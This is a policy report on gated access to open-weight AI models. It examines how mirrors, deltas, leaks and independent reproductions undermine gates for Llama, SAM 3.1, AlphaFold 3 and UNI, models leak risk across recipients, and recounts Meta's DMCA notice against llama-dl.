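These figures show that people now commonly download models from someone other than the developer. They include copies of models that never had a gate, such as DeepSeek's, so they don't measure how many people avoid gates. A person who gets Llama from lmstudio-community may be choosing a convenient format without thinking about Meta's form.

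10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) has more detail on how copies multiply, though it covers only models that other people altered after release. It found 3,471 altered models that appeared on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026, and 8,164 repackaged copies of them, or about 2.4 copies per model. However, other people made about 1,800 copies of one account's 192 models, or more than nine per model.

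Three accounts made 52% of the copies:

| Account | Repackaged copies | Share of all copies |
|---|---|---|
| mradermacher | 2,905 | 36% |
| Triangle104 | 936 | 11% |
| RichardErkhov | 364 | 4% |

The people who alter models and the people who repackage them are mostly different. Only 24% of the accounts that published altered models also repackaged any. The largest repackager, mradermacher, uses a partly automated process and has taken public requests in about 3,000 discussions. Another repackager, RichardErkhov, has published more than 26,000 models, so altered ones are a small part of its output. Neither needs an arrangement with the original uploader, because the files are public.

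10a Labs concludes that copies keep a model available whatever happens to its original page. If the original is removed, copies remain under other accounts, in other formats and on other sites such as Ollama, which distributes models for local use.

A host that wanted to remove copies could affect half of them by acting against the top three accounts. Triangle104's profile and models disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data, which removed up to 11% of the copies. But the researchers counted at least 1,011 repackaging accounts. Without the top three, almost 4,000 copies would remain across about a thousand accounts, whose owners could make more.

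The average of 2.4 may not apply to all gated models. People who want an altered model may be especially keen to save it, and an obscure research model may have no copies. But a popular gated model is likely to have more, since a single developer's release can attract every major repackager.

### Publishing only the differences

In 2023, some researchers tried to share their improvements to LLaMA without letting people bypass Meta's gate by publishing only the differences between their weights and Meta's. Vicuna, a chatbot that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and other universities fine-tuned from LLaMA, first came out this way. Its developers called the file of differences a delta.

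Suppose a model had just two weights:

| | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Original LLaMA | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.53 | −0.26 |
| Published delta | +0.03 | −0.06 |

A user who already has LLaMA adds the delta to its weights and gets the fine-tuned weights, 0.53 and −0.26. The delta won't work as a model without LLaMA because it contains only the change in each weight, not the starting value.

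OpenAssistant, a volunteer chatbot project, used a similar method based on XOR, an operation that compares two strings of bits and gives 1 wherever they differ and 0 wherever they match. If LLaMA's two weights were stored as 0101 and 0011, and the fine-tuned ones as 0110 and 0010, the published file would contain 0011 and 0001. Applying XOR to that file and the original LLaMA returns exactly 0110 and 0010, whereas adding a delta can introduce tiny rounding errors. But XOR recovers the fine-tuned model only if the user's copy of LLaMA matches the developers' copy bit for bit. Someone who had converted LLaMA with a different version of the software could end up with a useless file.

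Both methods protected the developers by letting them avoid distributing Meta's weights. They did less to protect the gate, because the arithmetic works just as well with a leaked copy of LLaMA as with an approved one.

The extra work also annoyed legitimate users. A delta has one number for every weight in the model, so it is as large as the model. For a 13-billion-weight model at 16 bits per weight, a user needed 26 GB for LLaMA, another 26 GB for the delta and enough memory to combine them. Once one person had combined them and shared the result, everyone else could skip the work, and people soon uploaded combined versions of Vicuna to Hugging Face.

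Vicuna's developers stopped releasing deltas in June 2023, when they published complete weights for version 1.3, although it was still based on the first LLaMA. A month later, the Llama 2 licence explicitly allowed people to distribute modified versions, which removed the legal reason for using deltas. Vicuna 1.5, based on Llama 2, also came out as a complete model.

Many people still publish only their changes, as adapters, which are small files that modify a base model when a program loads both. They do this mainly because an adapter can be a hundredth of the size of the full model or less. An adapter for a gated Llama model still requires a copy of Llama, but the user can get one from Unsloth.

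## Whom does a gate keep out?

A gate mainly keeps out people who won't look for the weights elsewhere and honest applicants whom the developer turns down. Criminal groups and state-backed laboratories can usually get around it easily, unless nobody has posted a copy and no open model is nearly as good.

### The cost of getting past a gate

Someone a developer wants to exclude has four options: apply truthfully and hope for approval, apply under false details, find a copy of the weights, or use a comparable model that has no gate. The gate costs that person only as much as the cheapest option:

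cost = min(truthful application, false application, copy, comparable model)

The burden of an option includes money, effort, waiting, the risk of getting caught and any loss in quality from using a different model. If an option isn't available, its burden is infinite.

Stricter screening makes only the two kinds of application harder. If people can get a copy in five minutes, passport checks by the developer don't affect anyone willing to use that copy.

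A gate can also delay honest people more than dishonest ones. An honest applicant won't give false details, and if they also avoid unofficial copies, they can only apply truthfully or use a different model. Suppose a false application takes 15 minutes, downloading an unofficial copy takes five minutes and switching to another model takes a day. If the developer rejects the honest applicant, they lose a day, while a dishonest person can download the copy in five minutes.

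### An example: SAM 3.1

SAM 3.1 is a Meta model that finds and outlines objects in images and video. Meta's *SAM 3.1* page requires users to share their contact details. *sam3.1 / README.md*, research21's copy of the page's settings, shows that the form asks applicants for their name, date of birth, country, affiliation and job title, and records a location based on their IP address.

An independent researcher, landrock0720, wanted to use SAM 3 to label images of industrial materials, but Meta rejected the access request (*Request for Manual Review / Reset of Rejected SAM 3 Access*). The table estimates how long each option would then have taken. The download time is calculated for a 3.5 GB file at 100 megabits per second, and the other times are rough guesses.

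| Option | Cost after the rejection |
|---|---|
| Truthful application | Unavailable unless Meta reopens the request |
| False application | About 15 minutes for a new email address and account, plus any wait for approval |
| Copy | About 5 minutes to download, plus a short search |
| Comparable model | A day or more of testing, with possibly worse results |

Downloading a copy is the easiest way past the gate, and several copies are available. Æmotion Studio offers the weights in *SAM 3.1* so that its software can be installed "without users having to accept the gated terms one-by-one". The company Cubert hosts a copy of the earlier SAM 3, *SAM 3 (Segment Anything with Concepts) checkpoint (mirror)*, and notes there that Meta's page is gated and "this mirror is ungated".

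These copies appear to be lawful. Meta's *SAM License* (2025) lets people redistribute the model if they include the agreement, and its terms apply to anyone who uses the weights, wherever they got them. It prohibits military use, but labelling photos of industrial materials seems to be allowed. Meta's rejection therefore stopped landrock0720 from downloading the model from Meta's page, but did not remove any right to use it.

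The most popular copy, Comfy-Org's *SAM 3.1*, shows no gate and had 153,890 downloads in a month, compared with 79,176 for Meta's original page. The copy accounted for about two-thirds of the two pages' combined downloads, whereas the two ungated copies of Llama 3.2 1B accounted for only about 9% of the downloads counted for that model.

Comfy-Org's copy had 153,890 downloads, but many of those users would probably have chosen it even if the original had no gate, because Comfy-Org repackages models for ComfyUI, a program for building image and video workflows. Æmotion Studio's copy, which exists specifically to spare people the gate, had 23 downloads. Æmotion Studio's software has a much smaller audience, but the difference suggests that most people use whichever copy works with their program.

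### Casual users and hobbyists

Casual users want to try a model and may lose interest quickly. Automatic approval stops those who don't want to open an account or share an email address, and manual approval also stops those who won't wait. Getting through an automatic gate takes a few minutes and some personal information, but casual users have little reason to bother because a chatbot website or an ungated model is often good enough.

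Hobbyists already have suitable hardware and software, and they may spend evenings getting a model to work. A research application like the one for the first LLaMA excludes them outright, while automatic approval only slows them down a little.

Many hobbyists never encounter the gate because the guides and software they use link to or download copies from elsewhere. Comfy-Org's guide to using SAM 3.1 links to Comfy-Org's own copy. A Chinese installation guide on GitCode includes a command that downloads SAM 3 from ModelScope, a Chinese model hub, without an access token. An add-on for ComfyUI automatically downloads Æmotion Studio's copy and uses Meta's page only if that fails.

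A gate can prompt people to make new copies. In *Disable "gated access", it is Apache 2*, the user kno10 complained about a gate on a model whose licence let anyone repost it. The user had considered uploading an ungated copy and warned the developer that such copies would distort its download statistics.

### Honest researchers without an affiliation

Manual approval is hardest on honest applicants without an institutional affiliation. Some gates, such as the one for SDXL 0.9 and those for some medical models, require an institutional email address, which an independent researcher may not have. Even when the form accepts any address, the developer can reject the applicant without explanation.

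At least ten people appealed publicly on Hugging Face in 2026 after Meta rejected their requests for SAM 3 or SAM 3.1. Besides landrock0720, they included:

- VSVedeneev, in *Request to Reconsider Rejected Access for Automotive Wheel Segmentation Research*, who wanted to separate the parts of alloy wheels in product photos;
- CUDDLIU, in *Request to reset rejected SAM 3.1 access application*, who worked for a robotics company in Shanghai and wanted to help robots recognise stairs and obstacles;
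- stone0218, in *reset of SAM 3.1 access request*, who wanted to track characters and props in short video dramas for a media company in Chongqing;
- liangzi001, in *Request for reconsideration / reset of rejected SAM 3.1 access*, an independent developer in China who was making 3D characters and props;
- kowsalyaretykle, in *Request rejected*, who planned non-commercial research and prototypes of interactive features for outlining objects in images;
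- Ricky0626, H2Ovo and NancyYEE, graduate students at three Chinese universities.

The tenth was hallowheart, the applicant from the Harbin Institute of Technology. None of the ten quoted a reason from Meta. VSVedeneev and CUDDLIU guessed that their answers had been unclear or incomplete, and liangzi001 wrote that Meta had given no reason.

Hugging Face doesn't let rejected applicants correct a mistake and apply again unless the developer reopens the request. liangzi001 added a name to a public profile and published a page about the project to make it easier for Meta to check who they were, although Comfy-Org offers the file without a form.

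US restrictions might explain hallowheart's rejection. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020) put the Harbin Institute of Technology on a list of organisations that need a US government licence to receive American goods, software or technology covered by export rules. The bureau said the institute had sought US technology for Chinese missile programmes, and it set a "presumption of denial" for licence applications. CCAS's *CHINA-US*, summarising a South China Morning Post report, says the listing cut the institute off from MATLAB, a widely used engineering program.

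Meta's SAM licence also bars users who are "the target of Trade Controls", a term that includes export controls. If the listing makes the institute a target, hallowheart couldn't lawfully use a mirror either, but could still download one in about five minutes.

None of this proves why Meta rejected the request. The 2020 rule came out years before SAM 3 and doesn't mention Meta, and hallowheart's post doesn't mention the restrictions. The listing also can't explain why Meta rejected landrock0720 and liangzi001, who both described themselves as independent. Seven of the ten applicants were at Chinese institutions or companies or gave China as their country. Meta might be screening by country, or Chinese applicants might just have been more likely to appeal. Several posts use similar wording, so people may have copied the idea from each other.

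Others were still waiting or had received inconsistent answers. In *Access request review for SAM 3.1 gated repository*, chris16482, a co-founder of an Australian company that makes 3D scans of buildings, reported that a request was still pending. In *Hugging Face Gated Community*, an applicant for Llama 3.2 described a rejection for "reason unknown" and wanted to know why so they could decide whether to get the model elsewhere. The applicant in *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com* already had access through Meta's site, so the refusal on Hugging Face caused only confusion and extra work.

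These complaints can't show what share of applicants Meta rejects, because people it approved had no reason to appeal. The number of monthly downloads suggests that Meta approves many applicants. But the posts do show that some people with ordinary, apparently permitted projects don't get access.

### Criminal groups

A criminal group can get through automatic approval with a new email address. Manual approval is harder to get through, but the group can invent a plausible project or borrow the name of a real researcher. Checking identity documents would make this harder still, but it would not stop the group from getting a copy of the weights from someone who already has them.

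Criminals may prefer to get the weights from a torrent or mirror, which leaves the developer no record of the download, even when they could easily pass the gate. A false application can still give the developer or hub an email address and an IP address. The gate's records will therefore tend to omit the people the developer would most like to find.

A group that wants to write phishing emails has little need for one particular gated model, because comparable open models are easy to get. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), advanced open-weight models tend to be only several months behind the best proprietary ones. It also describes open models as "empirically common for some forms of misuse", because people can use them discreetly and alter them as they like.

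A gate could matter much more for a model with a dangerous capability that no open model has. As long as no copy of the weights was public, a group that wanted to misuse the model would have to get its application approved, persuade someone with access to share the weights, or steal them. Even a delay of a few months might be useful, for example if it gave defenders time to fix vulnerable software.

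### State-backed laboratories and the Llama case

A state-backed laboratory has more money than a criminal group and can often apply through people with real academic positions. A developer that screens by affiliation can stop a military institute that applies under its own name, but it would have more trouble stopping a university that works with the institute.

In November 2024, Reuters reported that six Chinese researchers had built a military chatbot, ChatBIT, from one of Meta's Llama models (Pomfret and Pang, 2024, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*). Two of the researchers' three institutions belong to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of China's armed forces. The researchers designed ChatBIT to gather and process intelligence and help with operational decisions. Meta's terms ban military use, and Meta's director of public policy told Reuters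 that any use by the Chinese military was unauthorised.

Accounts differ on which version of Llama the researchers used. Pomfret and Pang named Llama 2 13B but said Meta had released it in February 2023. Meta released the first LLaMA that month and Llama 2 in July. In another version of the story, Reuters called the model "an earlier Llama 13B", and The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* calls it Llama-13B.

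The most detailed account of ChatBIT is *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (2024), by Sunny Cheung, an analyst at the Jamestown Foundation, a US research institute. Cheung wrote that ChatBIT was based on Llama 2, but he cited Meta's paper on the first LLaMA and described a model with 13 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens (words or parts of words), that beat GPT-3. Those details fit the first LLaMA, so ChatBIT was very probably built on that model.

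Meta offered the first LLaMA only to researchers it approved. Neither Reuters nor Cheung explains how ChatBIT's developers got the model. Some of them worked at the Beijing Institute of Technology and Minzu University, so one could have applied as an academic. They could also have used the 2023 torrent or one of the many copies made from it. A copy would have been the easiest to get, but there is no direct evidence that they used one.

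Even if ChatBIT's weights came from the leak, the researchers didn't need the leak, because Llama 2 was available well before they published their paper in 2024. Other Chinese defence researchers used Llama 2. According to Cheung, a team at the state aircraft manufacturer AVIC used it to plan radar jamming in a simulation and reported that the system's score improved by about 25–31%. Researchers at an institute under the arms manufacturer NORINCO used the 70-billion-weight version to simulate troops.

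ChatBIT's usefulness is much less clear. Its developers reported that it beat the 13-billion-weight Vicuna on BLEU and ROUGE, but these measure how closely a model's wording matches a reference answer, which is a poor test of military value. Reuters couldn't confirm the model's abilities, and the paper didn't specify whether anyone had put it into service. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president at Meta, pointed out that its developers had added only 100,000 military dialogue records, which she called "a drop in the ocean" compared with the data used to train most such models.

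Cheung called Meta's restrictions "paper tigers", and Özcan and colleagues concluded that access to weights is a more pressing concern than licence terms. The case supports them on enforcement, since the ban didn't stop people who were willing to publish papers about breaking it. But it is weaker evidence about strict gates, because Meta had dropped most of its screening by July 2023.

A stricter gate on Llama would probably do even less to hinder a Chinese laboratory now, because China has strong open models of its own. A military laboratory there can use these without an American company's permission. In Longpre and colleagues' data on models created in the year to August 2025, Chinese developers' models had 17.1% of downloads and American developers' had 15.8%.

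### When a small delay is enough

The main reply to these objections is that a gate can be useful without stopping determined people, because some misuse is impulsive. Someone angry with a classmate may want to make a humiliating image that evening but give up if the software requires a real name and a day's wait. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a similar argument for removing models from hosting sites.

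The argument is plausible, but it depends on what else is available. A gate stops only people who find even the easiest remaining option too much trouble. Suppose a model takes five minutes to get, and a gate then adds a one-day wait. If nothing similar is available elsewhere, the gate stops everyone who would spend five minutes but not wait a day. If an ungated copy takes six minutes to get, the gate stops only people who would give up over the extra minute. An impulsive person is also likely to pick the easiest tool, which may never have had a gate.

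No study seems to have measured how much gating reduces downloads. In *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared popular and unpopular models among 66,909 on Hugging Face, using 31 features such as documentation length, model size and number of code examples, but none of the features recorded whether a model was gated. They also intended to exclude gated and private models, but that step removed nothing, so either no such models were left by then or the check missed them.

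Longpre and colleagues measured the share of downloads that went to gated models, which doesn't show how many people a gate turned away. Llama was popular enough to get millions of downloads with a gate, but it might have had many more without one.

Automatic downloads inflate the counts, but reusing a local copy lowers them. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of open language models, notes that a large deployment can therefore count as a single download. It still found that Hugging Face's counts followed the same trends as other usage data, so they may be good enough to detect a large effect from gating.

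Models whose developers remove the gate could provide a better test. Hugging Face could compare how many different users downloaded each model in the weeks before and after the change, with similar models that stayed gated as a control. It would also have to count downloads of ungated copies, since some of the apparent increase would come from people switching from those copies to the official page. This would show how many people a gate discourages, but not how many of them would have misused the model.

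## Can a gate hold when recipients are few and vetted?

A gate may prevent leaks for years when the recipients are identifiable researchers with reputations to protect. Google DeepMind has shared the weights of AlphaFold 3, a biology model, on request since November 2024, and nobody seems to have reported a leak. But a rival company had published a model of similar accuracy two months before DeepMind began sharing the weights, so restricting access to them did little to keep the capability scarce.

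### How the risk grows with the number of recipients

Suppose a developer gives the weights to n people, and each of them leaks with probability p, whatever the others do. One person keeps the weights private with probability 1 − p, and all n people do so with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one leak is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Recipients | p = 0.01% | p = 0.1% | p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
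| 50 | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| 668 | 6% | 49% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Meta approved 668 entities for access to OPT-175B in the first 12 weeks. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the model, the chance of at least one leak was about 50%.

Nobody knows, for any real gate, the chance p that a given recipient leaks the weights, and a small group provides too little data to estimate it well. If 50 people have the weights and none of them leaks, p could still be as high as 5.8% at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that p was no more than 0.1%, a developer would need about 3,000 recipients without a leak, which is too many for a small gate.

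The formula also assumes that recipients act independently, which they don't, because demand for a model affects all of them at once. Suppose half of all gated models interest nobody and never leak, while each recipient of a popular model leaks it with probability 0.2%. The average probability per recipient is still 0.1%, but with 1,000 recipients a popular model has an 86% chance of leaking. The overall rate is 43%, so the formula's 63% overstates the risk across all models but understates it for popular ones.

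Counting approved accounts can understate n, which should include everyone able to copy the file. A university that keeps one copy on a shared computing cluster with loose permissions may expose it to hundreds of people. Mistral chose only a few customers to receive the model that became miqu, but an employee of one of them leaked it.

Staff turnover increases n even when the group seems stable. A programme with 50 members that replaces 10 of them each year will have given the weights to 100 people after five years. At p = 0.1%, that raises the chance of a leak from 5% to about 10%, if people who leave keep their copies. The risk of theft from the developer's storage doesn't depend on n, so approving fewer people won't reduce it.

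### AlphaFold 3's gate

AlphaFold 3 predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and how they fit together with DNA, RNA and other molecules. Google DeepMind developed it with Isomorphic Labs, a related company that uses it to look for new drugs.

When Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold3 on 8 May 2024, scientists could use it only through a free server. According to Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*, the server didn't let them predict how proteins behave in the presence of potential drugs, and the company said this balanced research access against its commercial interests. Scientists objected that they couldn't reproduce the work without the code or weights. That November, Google DeepMind published the code and began accepting applications for the weights.

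Google DeepMind's application form for the *AlphaFold 3* weights requires an organisational email address, a Google account, the applicant's name and country, and the name, country and website of a non-commercial organisation. If the organisation has no website, applicants can give a LinkedIn page or official company listing instead. Google aims to reply within two or three business days and can refuse anyone at its sole discretion. Applicants don't have to describe their research, so the form is more a check on whether they belong to an eligible organisation than on what they plan to do.

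AlphaFold 3's terms are much stricter than Meta's for Llama. Only non-commercial organisations, such as universities, research institutes and government bodies, may use the weights, and they may not do research on behalf of companies. Users may not train a similar model on AlphaFold 3's output. They may share the weights only within their organisation, under certain conditions, and may use only weights they received directly from Google. Someone who downloads a mirrored copy would therefore break the terms, whereas many Llama mirrors are lawful.

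Google DeepMind also puts an identifier unique to each application in the weights file. Google keeps time-stamped records of access and downloads, and deleting a Google account doesn't delete them. A researcher who posts an unaltered copy therefore risks being identified.

Some universities are stricter about sharing than the form requires. Boston University tells each user of its computing cluster to request a personal copy and to answer "No" when asked about giving colleagues access. HKU's *AlphaFold 3* has the same rule for the University of Hong Kong, and the University of Manchester's *Alphafold 3* instructions have users obtain the weights individually and keep them in their own storage. Personal copies make a leak easier to trace, but they also increase the number of copies that could leak.

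AlphaFold 3's weights are only about 1 GB, so file size can't explain why they apparently haven't leaked, as it might for OPT-175B. Some software developers also respect the gate. *AlphaFold3-family model weights, converted to run in one package* offers seven openly licensed models that run in AlphaFold 3's own code, but it excludes AlphaFold 3's weights, which "are not here and will not be", so users have to supply their own copy.

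Two years without a reported leak is a much better record than LLaMA's six days. How much of this is due to the vetting is unclear, because Google DeepMind's form and instructions don't give the number of recipients. The record would be impressive if there were thousands, but if there were only a few dozen, the formula predicts roughly this result even for a fairly careless group. Many people also had little reason to want a leaked copy, since they could use the free server or download a similar model.

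### Reproducing AlphaFold 3

The first of these similar models, Chai-1, came out four months after the AlphaFold 3 announcement. On 9 September 2024, Chai Discovery's *Introducing Chai-1* (2024) reported a 77% success rate on PoseBusters, a test of predicting how small molecules attach to proteins, compared with 76% for AlphaFold 3. Anyone could use Chai-1 through a website, even for commercial drug discovery. The weights were initially for non-commercial use only, according to the preprint, *Chai-1* (2024), but they now have the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

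Boltz-1 followed in November, the same month that Google DeepMind began taking applications. Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues (2024) reported in *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling* that the model was about as accurate as AlphaFold 3. They published the weights, training code and data under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, described its own reproduction of AlphaFold 3 in *Protenix* in January 2025. Maginative's *Google DeepMind Makes AlphaFold 3 Open Source for Academia* notes that ByteDance and Baidu had developed similar models by the time academics could apply for the weights.

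Wohlwend and colleagues reproduced AlphaFold 3 without Google's weights. They started from the method in the supplement to Google DeepMind's paper and trained mainly on the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of molecular structures, with the same cutoff date as AlphaFold 3. They needed about a quarter of the computing time.

Building Boltz-1 was still a large project for a university. Ouyang, in *Democratizing science with Boltz-1*, describes four months of work by a team of PhD students, with extra computing from the US Department of Energy and a biotechnology company, Genesis Therapeutics. The MIT team put the result online for everyone, so a small criminal group that would struggle to do the same work wouldn't have to.

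MIT News' *MIT researchers introduce Boltz-1, a fully open-source model for predicting biomolecular structures* says that the restrictions on AlphaFold 3 drew criticism and started a global race to build a version that companies could use. A less restrictive licence might have given rivals less reason to spend months on a copy. Google DeepMind would have given up some of the commercial advantage it wanted to protect, but it lost much of that advantage anyway.

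AlphaFold 3 kept a lead on some tasks. *AI-driven drug reposition for pathogens* (2026), a review, reports that on the FoldBench test it predicted how antibodies attach to their targets much better than other models, though it succeeded only 47.9% of the time. *Analysing open-source protein folding models for nanobody binding prediction* (2026) puts Boltz-2, the successor to Boltz-1, slightly below AlphaFold 3 in structural accuracy. But Boltz-2 can also predict how tightly a small molecule binds to a protein, which its developers' paper, *Boltz-2*, calls its key distinctive feature.

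By February 2026, AlphaFold 3 had also lost most of its lead in accuracy. According to ByteDance's project page, *Protenix*, Protenix-v1 outperformed AlphaFold 3 across diverse benchmarks with the same training cutoff, model scale and computing budget for predictions. Protenix-v1's weights are free for commercial use, so the AlphaFold 3 gate now makes little practical difference to many drug companies.

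### Pathology models and institutional email

Pathologists diagnose disease from thin slices of tissue. The AI model UNI converts images of these slices into numbers that other software can use, for example to classify cancers. Its developer, Mahmood Lab at Harvard and Brigham and Women's Hospital, checks applicants for access more closely than most developers on Hugging Face do.

According to Mahmood Lab's *Model Card for UNI*, an applicant's main email address on Hugging Face must come from their institution. The lab denies requests from Gmail, Hotmail and QQ addresses. It may also deny a request if it doesn't recognise the email domain, or if the applicant doesn't spell out their affiliation or says too little about the planned research. Approved users may use the model only for non-commercial academic research and may not pass it on, even to colleagues, who must register separately. The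 card's form for the newer UNI2-h has separate tick boxes for non-commercial use and the ban on distribution.

The email rule excludes people who have only a free address, while Hugging Face's own check does not. But a student or employee with a valid address can pass whatever they intend to do with the model, and so can someone who has broken into their account.

Other pathology models have similar or looser gates. Bioptimus, a French company, applies the same email rule to academic users of H-Optimus-1. It directs commercial users to run the model through Amazon's cloud service, install it on their own premises or contact the company. The Paladin team reviews requests for its model by hand. Google's Health AI Developer Foundations programme gives people access to Path Foundation as soon as they accept the terms.

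UNI's users are vetted, but there appear to be many of them. Mahmood Lab's page showed 99,860 downloads in a month. Many of these were probably repeat or automatic downloads, but if there was only one person for every hundred downloads, about 1,000 people had the weights. If each of them had a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak would be 63%.

The user eugenehp has already reposted the newer model, UNI2-h, on a page titled *UNI2-h (RLX staging)*. The page shows no gate and had 6,278 downloads in a month. It carries the warning "Do not re-upload without upstream permission" but doesn't mention any permission from Mahmood Lab. If the lab gave none, the repost is a leak.

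The motive seems to have been convenience, as eugenehp says the copy gives users of a program called RLX a stable place to download the model. eugenehp also credits the original developers, links to their page and asks others to respect the licence, so vetting for malice wouldn't catch someone like this. Any estimate of p has to include recipients who wouldn't consider themselves leakers.

UNI might be harder to reproduce than AlphaFold 3 because its training images came mostly from private collections at two Boston hospitals. To match it, a rival would need about 100,000 slides of its own. The computing is easier to obtain. Mahmood Lab trained UNI in 32 hours on 32 Nvidia A100 processors, which would cost about $1,500 at the $1.50 an hour that one early LLaMA user paid. Bioptimus and others have built comparable tools, so private data slows competitors without stopping them all.

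### Proposals for verified downloads

AlphaFold 3 and UNI mainly test whether a gate can protect commercial or academic terms. Google DeepMind consulted more than 50 experts and concluded that AlphaFold 3 did not materially increase risk compared with other available structure prediction tools (Griffin, Howard and colleagues, 2024, *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3*). If a model could help someone make a weapon, a leak would matter far more, and more people might try to cause one.

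For such models, Özcan and colleagues propose programmes that let only credentialed researchers download the weights. A programme would cover frontier models that exceed a safety threshold but have a clear scientific benefit. It would check that recipients were trusted researchers and hold them to security standards to prevent leaks and misuse. These standards go beyond the questions on the AlphaFold 3 and UNI forms. They could reduce p in the formula by making theft and accidental exposure less likely, while the credential check mostly limits n.

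Özcan and colleagues' main evidence is an analogy with dbGaP and UK Biobank, which give approved researchers access to genetic and health data. These databases show that institutions can vet researchers on a large scale, but they are weaker evidence about leaks, because hobbyists have much less use for thousands of strangers' medical records than for a powerful model. Özcan and colleagues also acknowledge that developers would have to keep paying for monitoring and infrastructure, and that some future models may be too dangerous for any level of open release.

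The controlled downloads that Tse and colleagues suggest and the gated tier in Toh and Jain's scheme are similar proposals with less detail.

Another problem with biological models is deciding which ones need a gate. Özcan and colleagues compare two reports that focused on different kinds of model. The US National Academies of Sciences looked mainly at specialised tools for designing proteins and other molecules, and found that these could not yet produce a pandemic pathogen on their own. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, looked mainly at general language models and warned that they were rapidly approaching expert performance in biology. A programme based on only one of these reports could leave the other kind of model ungated.

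Existing restrictions on biological models are mostly about commerce, so they don't show whether a gate can hold when recipients are few and vetted. The *AlphaGenome Model Terms of Use*, which cover Google's DNA-analysis model, bar commercial and clinical use and most training of other models. Those terms would do little to identify someone planning an attack.

Griffin and colleagues suggested checking requests as well as people. Companies that make DNA to order already screen what customers ask for, and Google DeepMind planned a narrow trial of screening on the AlphaFold server to prepare for more dangerous models. The researchers called request screening an open problem, and it works only while the model stays on the developer's server.

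Verified downloads in general face a serious difficulty. The smaller and better known the group of recipients, the easier it is to give them accounts on a server and keep the weights there. Özcan and colleagues recommend such controlled environments alongside downloads. Some researchers do need the file itself, for example to study how a model works internally or to analyse patients' images that a hospital won't send elsewhere. A developer could reasonably require applicants to explain why a server wouldn't be enough, which would reduce the number of recipients without rejecting anyone's research.

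### When vetting selects the wrong people

Credentials are an especially poor guide to safety in biology. Griffin and colleagues note that people need scientific expertise to use specialised biology models effectively, so the people most able to misuse one are likely to look like good applicants. Requiring an institutional email address would not have excluded the US Army biodefence scientist who, the FBI concluded in 2010, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001.

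Vetting can still help, because most people who might want to cause harm are not established scientists, and a known researcher is easier to investigate afterwards. But it also excludes useful work. Jeremy Wohlwend, a lead developer of Boltz-1, told Ouyang that researchers could learn a lot about improving these models from how companies use them. The AlphaFold 3 terms exclude those companies regardless of how safe they are.

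Even perfect vetting can't stop another developer from releasing an equivalent model. Özcan and colleagues point out that in 2025 Anthropic judged that its Opus 4 model carried potentially high weapons-related risks, while DeepSeek published weights for a model that beat Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure danger, so the two models may not have been equally risky.

The leak formula can include this possibility. If r is the chance that someone publishes an equivalent model, independently of any leak, the chance that the weights or an equivalent become public is:

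1 − (1 − p)^n × (1 − r)

If each recipient has a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights and outsiders have a 50% chance of reproducing the model independently, cutting the number of recipients from 1,000 to 50 lowers the chance that the model or an equivalent becomes public from 82% to 52%. Approving nobody would lower it only to 50%. A developer can make reproduction less likely by keeping its methods and training data private, though Google DeepMind published the method behind AlphaFold 3. Keeping them private also makes it harder for other scientists to check the work.

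## Can copyright or contract stop redistribution?

Developers can use copyright and contract to get some copies of gated weights taken off public websites, but they can't take back copies shared by torrent. It is also uncertain whether developers have any copyright in weights, because no court seems to have ruled on it.

Whether copyright or contract can stop redistribution matters mainly for models whose terms forbid reposting, such as the first LLaMA, SDXL 0.9 and AlphaFold 3. Many Llama mirrors posted since July 2023 are probably lawful, so Meta could object to them only if the uploader broke another licence term.

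### Meta's notice against llama-dl

The usual way to attack a copy on a website is a takedown notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law from 1998. The law shields websites from liability for what their users upload, provided they remove material when a copyright owner complains. Without that shield, a single claim of infringement can cost a host up to $150,000, according to GitHub's *Guide to the Digital Millennium Copyright Act*. If an owner complains about an entire repository, GitHub's procedure works like this:

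1. The owner sends a notice naming the work and the page that infringes it.
2. GitHub checks that the notice is complete, disables the page and tells the user.
3. The user can send a counter-notice, which says that the removal was a mistake.
4. GitHub passes the counter-notice to the owner, who has 10–14 days to sue.
5. If the owner doesn't sue, GitHub restores the page.

GitHub checks that a takedown notice meets the law's minimum requirements and leaves the two sides and their lawyers to settle who is right.

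After LLaMA leaked, Meta (2023) used this procedure against llama-dl, the repository where Shawn Presser had posted a tool for downloading the weights. A contractor, OpSec Online, sent the notice on Meta's behalf on 20 March, and GitHub published it the next day. Many people had already forked, or copied, the repository on GitHub. GitHub normally leaves forks alone unless the copyright owner lists them. But it may disable a whole network of more than 100 repositories if the owner states that, based on a representative number of forks, all or most of them infringe. Meta's notice included that statement in GitHub's exact wording, and GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories in the network.

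The repository seems to have held no weights, since Presser's script fetched them from other servers. Meta's notice doesn't settle this, because the accusation that GitHub's site was "hosting and/or facilitating the downloading" of Meta's property covers both a copy and a tool for getting one. A claim against a tool is harder to win, since Meta would have had to show both that it owned copyright in the weights and that offering the tool made Presser responsible for other people's copying.

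A draft counter-notice dated 31 March argued that nobody could own copyright in LLaMA because its weights were functional and produced by mathematical processes. The draft still had blanks for the sender's name and address, so the final version may have differed. Presser's side did file a counter-notice, which said the material didn't qualify for copyright protection, according to a summary of a Business Insider article in Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*. GitHub then restored the material, and Meta appeared to have taken no further legal action. If the counter-notice was filed on 31 March, GitHub's timetable would have brought llama-dl back around mid-April. It is unclear whether the other 402 repositories also came back.

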